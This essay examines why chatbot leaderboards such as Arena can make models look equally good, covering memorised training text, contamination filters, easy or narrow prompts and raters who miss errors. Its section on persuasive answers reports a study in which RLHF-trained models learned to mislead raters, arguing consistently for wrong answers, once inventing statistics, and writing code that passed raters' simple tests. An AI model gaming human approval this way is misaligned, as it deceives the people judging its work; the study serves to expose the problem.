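
Many of the long matches were licences, computer code and templates. The three models were base models, and Barmina and colleagues warn that fine-tuning could raise or lower the rates. If the rates for chatbots are even roughly similar, long verbatim passages can explain only a small part of apparent parity. Even if 3% of a model's answers contained such a passage, and each passage turned a certain loss into a win, the model's win rate would rise by only 3 percentage points. A larger effect would have to come from looser recall, such as paraphrased passages, leaked prompts and stock answers.

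Tools can now check individual answers for passages that occur word for word in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that highlights these passages and shows the source documents within the chat page. Barmina and colleagues have released a version for large batches, which an organiser could run on every answer in a test. Both tools need the full training data, which most companies keep private, and neither detects paraphrases.

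For closed models, researchers have to look for signs of memorisation in the answers, and these signs are easy to misread. One common method is to show the model a published text among slightly altered copies and check whether it favours the original. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured the original for 47.2% of a set of published location descriptions, and for the same share of unpublished ones. The model was apparently responding to something in the style of the unaltered text rather than drawing on memorised text.

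Other recent tests have had mixed results. *KMMMU* (2026) gave three leading models the first 35% of Korean exam questions and found no strong evidence that the models could complete the questions from memory, even when told the exam's name and year. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on the older MMLU exam fell when researchers reworded the questions, most sharply in the subjects with the most leakage. MMLU has been on the web for years, so it has had more time to spread through training data.

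### Memorised text and judged quality in nine models

Memorisation would matter little to a preference test if memorised answers were no better than others. De Wynter, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs*, examined the connection in nine models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT, LLaMA and BLOOM, an open multilingual model. They collected 75 texts from each model, using 15 prompts from each of five groups:

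- well-known openings, such as the first words of a Dickens novel
- extracts from the middle of speeches and articles
- titles in the style of scientific papers
- topics for blog posts
- knowledge questions

For every prompt, the researchers generated five texts and kept the longest. They did not have the models' training data, so they submitted the texts to five online plagiarism checkers. Human annotators marked factual errors, logical errors and what the researchers called discourse flaws, which include bad grammar, poor argument and straying from the topic.

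At least one checker flagged memorised text in 80.0% of the texts, and a majority of checkers did so in 39.8%. The copied parts were usually short, since on average the checkers rated 82.3% of the wording as original. De Wynter and colleagues report that texts with more memorised material tended to have fewer discourse flaws, with a correlation of about −0.4, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. For example, checkers flagged 89.3% of the texts from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, and annotators found discourse flaws in only 18.7%. For BLOOM, the figures were 53.3% and 73.3%.

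The pattern largely disappears within individual models. Correlations there range from −0.53 for text-davinci-003 to +0.81 for Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and average roughly zero across the nine models. Pooling all 45 combinations of model and prompt group in the published data reproduces the figure of −0.4. Comparing only the nine models' overall results gives a much stronger correlation, about −0.83. The study therefore mainly found that the models with more memorised text also wrote better. An obvious alternative explanation is that OpenAI had trained its GPT-3.5 models and ChatGPT to follow instructions, while BLOOM and LLaMA were base models. That training would have reduced rambling and malformed text whatever the models had memorised.

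The link between memorisation and factual errors is more consistent: it is negative in eight of the nine models, averaging −0.45 and reaching −0.98 in GPT-4. This is plausible, since a model that has stored a correct passage should get the facts right. But each model's correlation is calculated from five points, one for each prompt group. The models also got 88.2% of the knowledge questions wrong, and the researchers counted any answer too short for the checkers as fully original. Hard questions with short answers would therefore produce many errors and little measured memorisation, even if neither affected the other.

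When De Wynter and colleagues told ChatGPT to avoid existing text, the share of its wording that was original rose from 70.6% to 99.1%. Their comparison measured only copying, with no count of flaws before and after, so it does not show whether the answers got better or worse with less memorised text.

### What is known about human votes

No one appears to have published an experiment that changes only the amount of memorised text in chatbot answers and then counts raters' votes. The study of nine models does not test this, because its annotators looked for flaws and never chose between two answers. They also deliberately ignored prose style, where memorised human writing may have its greatest advantage.

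The closest statistical evidence concerns typical text. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked equally correct and measured how probable each answer was according to a large base model. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and each standard deviation of difference multiplied its odds of getting the higher helpfulness mark by 1.42 to 1.47. Moving from one standard deviation below average to one above raised an answer's chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points.

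Psychologists have long known that people like familiar text and more readily believe what is easy to read, so people may plausibly prefer typical wording. A model assigns high probability to passages it has memorised, so those passages would presumably benefit from this preference. But most high-probability text is not memorised, and the analysis did not separate the effect of probability from that of length or layout.

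*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, comes closer to an experiment on training text. Trained writers and AI models wrote short passages in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors, and readers compared them without knowing who had written which. Readers with a graduate degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages when the models were given only instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, and the same readers preferred the AI passages. The odds ratio for preferring the AI passages on quality rose from 0.13 to 1.87, where 1 means no preference.

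Training text can therefore change blind votes a great deal. But the fine-tuned model's passages were not verbatim copies, and the researchers attribute much of the change to the loss of typical AI mannerisms. ChatGPT had learned to write in an author's style, a real but narrow ability.

### Overlap filters and what gets past them

Organisers who worry about leakage usually remove test prompts that share too much wording with the training data. Geng and colleagues applied such a filter to Koala's web queries, dropping any that had a BLEU score above 20% against any training example. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of a text's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in another text. It combines these four shares, p1 to p4, as follows:

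BLEU = B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

B is a penalty that lowers the score when the tested text is shorter than the text it is compared with. Suppose the test prompt is "How do I ask my boss for a raise?"

| Training example | Words shared | Runs of 2, 3 and 4 words shared | BLEU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How should I ask my boss for a raise? | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8, 5 of 7, 4 of 6 | 75% | Prompt dropped |
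| What is the best way to request a higher salary from my manager? | 2 of 9 | None | 0% | Prompt kept |
| Comment demander une augmentation à mon patron ? | None | None | 0% | Prompt kept |

All three examples call for essentially the same advice, so training on any of them prepares a model for the test question, but the filter catches only the first.

The filter can miss even an exact copy of a prompt if the copy sits inside a longer text. If the nine-word prompt appeared in a 60-word training example, the score would be about 0.3% or 13%, depending on which text is the reference, and both are below the limit. Geng and colleagues do not say whether they compared the prompts with whole conversations or only with the users' questions. They also filtered only Koala's fine-tuning data, not the far larger body of text on which Meta had trained LLaMA.

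Developers now search more widely, but still mostly for shared wording. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a scan of all the models' training data for runs of eight words or word fragments that also occur in benchmark questions. The scan flagged 0.026% of documents in the worst-affected part of the data, but this kind of scan cannot count reworded questions.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much such filters miss. They searched Olmo 3's training data by meaning and had a language model judge whether each close match set the same task as a test item. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one match, as did 76% of a set of competition problems from the website Codeforces. They then ran these matches through published filters, including those for GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3. No filter removed more than 6.5%, and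 the filters together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

Even rare duplicates can raise test scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 training items in 10,000 duplicate a test item, and fine-tuning with duplicates at that rate raised scores on unseen MuSR problems by 10 to 11 percentage points. However, they had found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data they searched, so the experiment shows that leakage at a realistic rate could raise scores but doesn't establish that it raised Olmo's.

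Translated test questions are as hard to catch as paraphrased ones. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues showed in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) that training on translated test questions raises scores on the originals and evades checks for overlap. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), Abbas, Shammaa and Awad trained four small models on Arabic versions of MMLU questions. All four then scored higher on the English exam, with gains ranging from 2.8 percentage points for a Qwen model to 11.3 for a Mistral model, which rose from 57.7% to 69.0%. Two common tests for memorisation in English mostly failed to detect the exposure. The largest gains came from training on the entire translated exam, which is much more than a developer would probably include by accident.

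All these gains are in accuracy on questions with known answers, and nobody has measured how much memorised text increases a model's votes. A stricter filter that dropped every prompt with a counterpart in the training data would exclude much of what people use chatbots for, because thousands of people have already asked common questions such as how to request a raise.

### How familiar prompts narrow a gap

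A simple calculation shows how memorisation could produce apparent parity. Suppose a weaker model wins 50% of its comparisons with a stronger one on familiar prompts, where it has a good answer stored, and 25% on new ones. Each tie counts as half a win. If 60% of the test prompts are familiar, its overall win rate is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%

The Bradley–Terry formula turns these win rates into differences in score.

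| Share of familiar prompts | Weaker model's win rate | Apparent gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 191 points |
| 30% | 32.5% | 127 points |
| 60% | 40% | 70 points |
| 90% | 47.5% | 17 points |

An organiser can check for this effect by counting votes on familiar and new prompts separately. With 60 votes on familiar prompts and 40 on new ones, the difference of 25 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so even a test this small would probably detect it. But the difference alone would not prove memorisation, because familiar prompts also tend to be easier, and models may be closer on easy prompts for other reasons. The organiser would need to compare familiar prompts with new ones of equal difficulty.

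Someone who wants the standard explanation of photosynthesis gains nothing from an original one, so a model that recites it from memory deserves the vote. The weaker model's 40% win rate is therefore accurate for a user whose own requests are 60% familiar. But it would mislead a user with only 10% familiar requests, who should expect the weaker model to win 27.5% of comparisons.

Memorisation can also favour the stronger model. De Wynter and colleagues note that earlier research found that the largest models memorise the most, although their own results varied widely between models of similar size. If the stronger model in the example won 90% of comparisons on familiar prompts and 75% on new ones, it would win 84% overall in the same test, and the weaker model would look worse than it is.

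Both models may also have memorised the same text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that models from three companies had memorised largely the same passages from the same books, probably because they shared training data. Two models could therefore give nearly identical answers to a familiar prompt, and votes on that prompt would then split evenly even if the models were very different on everything else.

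## How easy and narrow prompts hide differences between models

Two models can score close together on prompts that are easy for both, even if neither has memorised them. For example, a small model and a large one can each write an adequate birthday message, so raters choose between them on minor matters of taste and the votes split roughly evenly.

Narrow prompts are a separate problem from easy ones. A narrow test covers only a few kinds of task, and the weaker model may have trained on exactly those. Koala, for example, did well on web queries similar to questions it had trained on. A set of olympiad problems is narrow but hard, while casual questions on a thousand subjects are easy but broad.

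### How easy prompts dilute a gap

Suppose the votes split evenly on 80% of the prompts, and the stronger model wins 90% of the rest. Its overall win rate is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

If easy prompts split evenly between two models, the stronger model's margin above 50% shrinks in proportion to the share of hard prompts. For example, if it wins 90% of comparisons on hard prompts, and these make up a fifth of the test, its margin falls from 40 percentage points to 8, so it wins 58% overall. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a lead of 56 rating points, compared with 382 on the hard prompts alone.

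The table repeats the calculation for other shares of hard prompts. The last column shows the result if raters give the weaker model 60% of the votes on easy prompts, perhaps because it is friendlier.

| Share of hard prompts | Stronger model's lead if easy prompts split evenly | Its lead if the weaker model wins 60% of easy prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 382 points | 382 points |
| 50% | 147 points | 108 points |
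| 20% | 56 points | 0 points |
| 5% | 14 points | −53 points |

If 20% of the prompts are hard, a mild preference for the weaker model on the easy ones is enough to produce an exact tie, and if only 5% are hard, the weaker model wins.

Mixing easy prompts with hard ones can also make a large improvement in the stronger model look minor on a leaderboard. If the model's win rate on the hard prompts rises from 70% to 90%, its lead on those prompts grows by 235 rating points. In the mixed test, its overall win rate rises only from 54% to 58%, and its lead grows by 28 rating points.

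More votes can help show which model is ahead. Ten votes on the hard prompts would usually show that the stronger model is better, while the mixed test would need about 260 to be as likely to show it. But extra votes will leave the measured lead near 56 points, and in a narrow test they give no information about the missing tasks.

Prompts can also be too hard. If both models fail, raters have little reason to prefer either, so their votes again split evenly or go to "both are bad". The most useful prompts are ones that one model can handle but the other can't, so the best choice of prompts depends on which models are in the test.

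In the 2024 *Chatbot Arena* paper, LMSYS measured how the gap between two models varied by topic. It took 30 prompts from each of eight topics on the site and had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 58% on travel plans and 53% on film recommendations. With 30 prompts per topic, the last two results are consistent with no difference between the models.

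GPT-4 won 65% of comparisons on basic Python questions and 67% on poems. Simple programming questions separated the models no better than poetry did, so a prompt's topic only partly explained how well it distinguished them.

### Finding the prompts that separate two models

Even prompts of the same type can differ in how well they separate models. In an example from Boubdir's team, two models had to write a sentence containing "jump", "pool" and "swimsuit", and both managed it. When the words were "kitchen", "sit" and "table", one model wrote about a man at a table, and the other wrote that the kitchen was sitting at the table.

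Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, tried to identify the second kind of prompt before anyone had voted. They took 100 prompts from each of five datasets, which ranged from small talk to questions designed to mislead, and collected answers from six small open models. For each pair of answers, they recorded the probability that each model had given to every token it wrote. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to one and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

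KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the rescaled probabilities of the i-th token in the first and second answers. The result is zero when the two sets match and grows as they diverge. This measure is crude because it compares the models' confidence and ignores what the answers mean, but it was useful for some pairs.

Boubdir and colleagues sorted the prompts by this measure and asked up to ten people to compare each pair of models. For two versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, the top fifth of the prompts produced 55% fewer ties than a random fifth. For two versions of another model, Dolly, the reduction was 22%. Sorting helped much less when the models came from different families. For the larger Flan-T5 and the larger Dolly, choosing prompts by the same measure produced 1% more ties than choosing them at random, and choosing by a related measure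 produced 10% fewer. Boubdir and colleagues point out that models from different families already tied less often, so there were fewer ties to eliminate.

The choice of prompts affected the ranking. Over the full set, the larger Flan-T5 led the smaller one by 65 points. With the prompts in random order, the smaller model was ahead after 30% of them. When the researchers started with the prompts they expected to produce the fewest ties, the larger model led from early on.

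A test made up only of prompts that separate two models would exaggerate the gap between them, since it would leave out the many requests that both handle equally well. Boubdir and colleagues warn of this bias and recommend the method for deciding which comparisons to pay for first, not which prompts to exclude.

### What people ask on public sites

Arena's prompts cover a wide range of subjects. When LMSYS grouped similar prompts for the *Chatbot Arena* paper, it found 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1% of the total. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, about 28% of prompts concerned software, 25% writing and language, and 17% the sciences, with some prompts counted in more than one category. By November 2026, about a third of the site's text votes were on software prompts.

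Arena has much less data in languages other than English. In January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. In December 2025, its French leaderboard had 51,497 votes for 176 models. The first-placed model could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 23rd, and the ninth anywhere from 1st to 47th, so a French speaker choosing a chatbot would learn little from the order.

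Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) had a language model check over a million Arena prompts against seven criteria for difficulty, including whether a prompt needed specialist knowledge, several steps of reasoning or technical accuracy. A prompt counted as hard if it met at least six. "Hello" meets none of the criteria, and "what is cake" meets one. A request for the precise amount of each nutrient in a hydroponic solution for lettuce meets six.

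About 20% of the prompts were hard by this standard, the same share as in the first example above. Li, Chiang and colleagues found in *Chatbot Arena Categories* that the share had been rising since the site opened. It also rose during the school year, when students may have been asking for homework help. By late 2025, LMArena put the share at about a third.

The labels are only a rough guide to difficulty, because the language model assigns them from the prompt alone, without data on how well chatbots answer it. One prompt labelled hard is a request for a step-by-step solution of the Gaussian integral, a standard textbook exercise that a model could reproduce from memorised training text.

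LMArena later added a stricter category for prompts that a language model judged to have come from an expert in the subject. These made up 5.5% of all prompts. About three in ten of them did not count as hard under the earlier criteria. Most of those were advanced questions on non-technical subjects, so the earlier criteria had evidently favoured technical prompts. One such question described a railway incident in which a track team's standard phrase misled the controller, and asked what kinds of miscommunication and bias were involved.

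Prompts also become easier as models improve. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) measured how often Arena voters chose "both are bad" when two of the top 25 models met. The rate was 17% to 20% before reasoning models appeared and has since fallen to about 9%. On software prompts from experts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Gostev notes that people now ask for more, so these figures may understate the improvement. A prompt that only the best model could answer in 2024 may now get a good answer from most of the top 25.

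### Rankings on hard and expert prompts

Meta's Llama 3 shows how a mixture of prompts can make models appear equally good. In the spring of 2024, the 70-billion-parameter version rose to the top of Arena's English leaderboard alongside much more expensive models. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) examined 8,266 of its comparisons with five leading models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Nearly a third had no winner. In the rest, Llama 3 won between 48% and 51% against each opponent. Removing repeated prompts changed these figures by at most 1.4 percentage points, so repetition does not explain the close results.

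The even overall result hid differences between types of prompt. As the number of difficulty criteria rose from none to seven, Llama 3's win rate fell from the high 50s to the low 40s. It did best on brainstorming and writing and worst on mathematics and translation. On open-ended creative requests, such as the first chapter of a novel, it won about 60% of the time. The pattern resembles the last column of the table above, where the weaker model's wins on easy prompts offset its losses on hard ones. LMSYS based the difficulty analysis on only about 1,000 comparisons spread over eight levels, so the figure for each level is imprecise.

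The Hard Prompts leaderboard, which draws on many more votes, showed the same pattern. Claude 3 Opus overtook the large Llama 3 there. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was about level with an early version of GPT-4 on all English prompts but fell well behind it on hard ones.

The gaps between models were wider still in LMArena's expert category. Small samples spread scores out by chance, so the analysts compared the expert votes with equally large random samples of all votes and of votes on hard prompts. The top 30 models spanned 56 points on all prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. At those scores, the first model would beat the thirtieth 58% of the time on all prompts and 62% on expert prompts. The difference is modest, and most of these models scored close together even on expert prompts.

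For some pairs the change was much larger. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, based on data from December 2025, compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with xAI's Grok 4.1. After an adjustment for style, their scores were as follows:

| Prompts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 | Expected win rate for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,460 | 1,465 | 49% |
| Expert | 1,545 | 1,440 | 65% |

Claude's advantage on expert prompts could hardly have shown in the general ranking. If expert prompts are 5.5% of the total and the models are equal on everything else, winning 65% of the expert prompts adds less than one percentage point to Claude's overall win rate, or about 6 points to its score.

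LMArena attributes the wider gaps to the higher standards of expert users. That may be partly right, but on Arena the person who writes the prompt also casts the vote, so selecting expert prompts changes both the questions and the raters. Separating the two effects would require giving the same expert prompts to ordinary raters, which LMArena did not do.

The expert ranking has some outside support. LMArena compared it with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work. Five models appear in both, though not always in identical versions, and the two rankings differ only in whether Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 comes second. Two random orderings of five models would match at least this closely about one time in 24.

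In *Chatbot Arena Categories*, however, Li and colleagues compared the rankings in different categories and found fairly high correlations throughout, even between creative writing and the technical subjects. The choice of prompts will rarely put a very weak model above a very strong one. It matters most among models that are close overall, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between. For instance, OpenAI's o1-mini did better on mathematics and worse on creative writing than models of similar overall rank.

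### How convenience narrows a test

Organisers usually narrow a test unintentionally, by excluding prompts that are expensive or awkward to judge. The models often differ most on these prompts.

Programming is the clearest example of how narrow prompts hide differences between models. Koala's developers left it out of their test because they reasonably doubted that crowdworkers could check code. But GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 was widest on demanding programming tasks, so a test without them would have made Llama 2 look closer to GPT-4, and readers could not have known by how much.

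Testing only in English can hide differences between models in other languages, as well as declines caused by training. Wang and colleagues found that LLaMA's multilingual performance fell after it was trained on ShareGPT conversations, which an English-only comparison would have missed.

Length limits save reading time, but they exclude tasks such as long reports and contracts. They can also put one model at a disadvantage, as probably happened to ChatGPT in the *AlpacaFarm* test. Most prompts on public sites are short anyway. In January 2024, the average Arena prompt had 95 tokens and the average answer had 269. By October that year, about 10% of prompts were longer than 500 tokens.

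Single-turn tests, in which each model answers one message, can't show whether a model remembers an earlier instruction or corrects a mistake when a user points it out. Arena allows longer conversations, but the average in January 2024 was 1.3 turns.

Researchers sometimes also remove tasks because one model does badly on them. Boubdir and colleagues left two of the five datasets out of their comparison of MPT-7B-Instruct and Falcon-7B-Instruct because MPT's answers on them were so poor. Falcon still led by 227 points on the other three. Leaving them out avoided paying people to judge unusable text, but it also excluded the tasks on which MPT was known to be weakest.

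Leaving long, technical or multilingual tasks out of a test tends to favour the weaker model. These tasks take more effort to judge, and they are usually harder for the model too. There are exceptions, since a small model trained mainly on code might be at a disadvantage in a test without programming.

### Models that tie in chat but differ on long tasks

Long tasks are probably the biggest gap in what chat tests cover today. Many people now use models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Arena runs a separate service for agents. In one week in 2026, its sessions averaged 16.5 tool uses, and about a third ended with the model reading at least 128,000 tokens, more than a thousand times the length of the average chat prompt in 2024.

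Small differences in reliability can add up over many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, and a single error ruins the task. On a one-step task, both models will be right 96% of the time. If raters always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one and otherwise split evenly, the better model wins 51% of comparisons. On a 16-step task, the better model succeeds 85% of the time and the other 61%, so the better model wins 62% of comparisons. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, so the true effect may be smaller.

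Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks 69 models on such work. Instead of blind votes, it uses signs of success from over a million sessions, such as whether the task was completed, whether the user praised the result or complained, and how well the model responded to corrections. The service assigns models to sessions at random, so differences in what people ask should even out. The methods are too different for the scores to be compared with those from chat, but the positions on 22 November 2026 can be set side by side:

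| Model and effort setting | All chat prompts | Software prompts in chat | Coding Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1st | 1st | 7th |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5th | 9th | 5th |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8th | Below 15th | 1st |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | Below 15th | 15th | 8th |

Restricting Arena's chat test to software prompts did not spread the best models out. The top 15 on those prompts were within 22 points of one another, compared with 34 points for the top 15 on all prompts. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Coding Index, was not among the top 15 on software prompts in chat.

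Part of Fable's lead on the index may come from extra effort. Its typical task took about an hour and cost $33, compared with 17 minutes and about $2 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable was less dominant on the task-completion signal, where it ranked second and Gemini 4 Carbon sixth. A buyer with a limited budget might still choose the Gemini model, but would need both rankings to understand the choice.

### Whether everyday prompts are the right test

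Defenders of public arenas can reply that people do ask easy questions. If two models are equally good at writing emails and suggesting films, a tie on those prompts is an accurate result for that use. In a 2024 presentation, LMSYS called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric", and Arena now describes its text leaderboard as a ranking for everyday chat.

When two models tie on easy prompts, people who mostly send such prompts can save money by choosing the cheaper one. In November 2026, Arena listed MiMo-V2.6-Pro 46 points behind the leader, at about a tenth of the leader's price. That gap implies that users should prefer its answers to the leader's in 43% of comparisons. Someone who mostly wants help with emails has little reason to pay ten times as much, and a test made up entirely of expert prompts would lead that person to choose the wrong model.

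No single mix of prompts represents everyday use. LMSYS expected Arena's early users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try new models, and they may ask different questions from someone using a chatbot at work. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied over 580,000 prompts and 100,000 comparisons from services run by Scale AI, a data company. People in science and engineering mainly wanted problems solved, while lawyers relied heavily on chatbots for drafting. Profession also affected which models people preferred.

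A model's rank depends on the mix of prompts, so people who use chatbots for different work could reasonably follow different rankings. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth on all of Arena's chat prompts but first on its creative writing prompts. When LMArena recalculated its scores in 2025 so that each of the eight largest occupational fields counted equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and Claude Opus 4.1 second, but Claude was ahead of Gemini on expert prompts.

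An average over prompts also gives every vote the same weight, although some requests matter far more than others. Someone might ask a chatbot for 95 recipes and advice on five contracts in a year. If two models tie on the recipes and one is much better on the contracts, the overall result will be close to even, but one bad contract could cost more than all the recipes are worth.

Everyday use also changes, because people stop asking for things that models do badly. The growing share of hard prompts on Arena suggests that they ask for more as models improve. If two models tie on the requests a company's staff make today, the company would therefore be unwise to rely only on that tie when choosing a model for the next two years.

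## Who judges, what they are asked, and which errors they miss

Even a hard prompt distinguishes two models only if raters can tell which answer is better. Finding a wrong date or a faulty line of code may take special knowledge, several minutes or a web search. A rater who misses the mistake will choose on other grounds, so the vote won't reflect the difference in accuracy.

### How missed errors shrink a gap

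Suppose one model is wrong and the other right on 30% of the prompts, and votes otherwise split evenly. A rater who notices the error votes for the correct answer, and a rater who misses it is equally likely to choose either. If raters notice 30% of the errors, the better model's win rate is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × (0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50%) = 54.5%

If they notice every error, it wins 65% of comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its lead is 31 points in the first case and 108 in the second.

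An answer can also be more attractive because it is wrong, for example if it gives a definite figure where an accurate answer would be tentative. The last column of the table shows the results if wrong answers win 60% of the votes when raters miss the error.

| Errors that raters notice | Better model's win rate if missed errors split the vote | Its win rate if wrong answers win 60% when missed |
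|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 47% |
| 30% | 54.5% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 59% | 57.8% |
| All | 65% | 65% |

It would take about 43 votes to show that the better model is ahead if its true win rate is 65%, and about 470 if it is 54.5%. As with easy prompts, extra votes would not restore the rest of its lead. If wrong answers are more attractive and raters notice very few errors, more votes only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

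### Which mistakes affect a rating

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much different mistakes affect people's ratings. They collected 900 texts, some from four language models and some written by people. Each text was meant to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, and the researchers then estimated how much each kind lowered the first group's ratings.

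Six of the ten had a measurable effect, and the other four were the rarest. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes what the article said, lowered it much less. The first group may have missed these errors, or noticed them and not minded much, and the ratings don't show which. The estimate also covers only errors that the second group found, so it leaves out any that both groups missed.

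To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated it below the answer beside it over 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then found other faults in it.

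### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers, who marked errors as before. The three researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone of the answers | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
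|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so the true error rates for the three tones may differ less than they appear to. They also acknowledge that their marks were not strictly unbiased. But chance is very unlikely to explain the gap of 22 percentage points between the two sets of marks on assertive answers.

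Part of the gap comes from how Hosking and colleagues combined the marks. Four people judged each answer and the majority decided, with an even split counting as half an error, so an error that only one person noticed was not counted. If each worker noticed 30% of the errors, independently and without false alarms, this rule would record about 22% of them. That is close to the 21% implied by the middle row, so the 30% in the worked example is realistic for raters like these. The same arithmetic implies that each worker noticed about 18% of the errors in assertive answers and 55% in cautious ones. With those rates, the better model in the example would win 52.7% and 58.2% of comparisons, respectively.

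These workers had more encouragement to check facts than most raters do, because the instructions asked them to use Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the typical worker made over £13 an hour, so a pair must typically have taken less than three minutes. In that time the worker had to read a prompt and two answers and look for several kinds of error in each answer.

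### How the question changes the answer

Asking people to check a text for errors first can change their overall opinion of it. Hosking and colleagues also had the error-checking group score each text from 1 to 5. For almost every kind of error, these scores followed the errors more closely than scores from people who had not been asked to check. Arena asks visitors which answer they prefer but does not ask about accuracy.

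Some tests include accuracy but don't score it separately. In Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?*, a 2023 comparison of four open chatbots, professional annotators considered both helpfulness and truthfulness but gave a single mark from 1 to 8. A mark in favour of one answer might mean it was more accurate, or less accurate but much more useful.

Hugging Face also had GPT-4 mark the same answers. Its marks correlated with the annotators' marks at 0.60 on brainstorming, 0.44 on question answering and 0.33 on code. Hugging Face suggests that people were better at noticing inaccuracies. Without an independent check of the answers, though, GPT-4 finding faults that the annotators missed could also explain these figures.

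### Short deadlines and answers trained to persuade

Training a model on human approval may also make its errors harder for raters to notice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program called a reward model learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and developers then train the chatbot to score well with it. The chatbot can raise its score by giving more answers that are correct or more that merely seem correct.

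Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave raters two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, 35 freelancers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to choose the correct answer, so they could only skim the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes' reading. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Raters in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments.

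The researchers compared how often raters accepted wrong answers from the model before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Approval predicted from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Approval predicted from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing two very simple tests, like those raters write | 29.6% | 47.9% |

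Raters approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In the reading task, raters accepted more than half of the trained model's wrong answers, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin. This corresponds to the last column of the first table, where wrong answers attract votes.

Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which raters easily noticed. After training, it argued consistently for one side, and in one case it supported a wrong answer with invented statistics that a rater cited as the reason for agreeing. Its programs also became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. The raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's output, using the full three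 minutes on the reading task both times and writing slightly more tests for its programs.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the problem comes from rewarding approval, not from the training method itself. Time also matters, since groups of three to five people with no deadline produced the answer key for the reading task.

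These were small models with about 7 billion parameters, and the raters judged one answer at a time. Errors might be easier to see in a pairwise comparison if a correct answer appeared beside the wrong one. But most chatbots in preference tests were trained on human approval in some form, so their mistakes may be harder to notice than those of models without that training.

### Crowdworkers and experts

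Several studies have measured how closely crowdworkers' judgments match those of more knowledgeable people. They commonly use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

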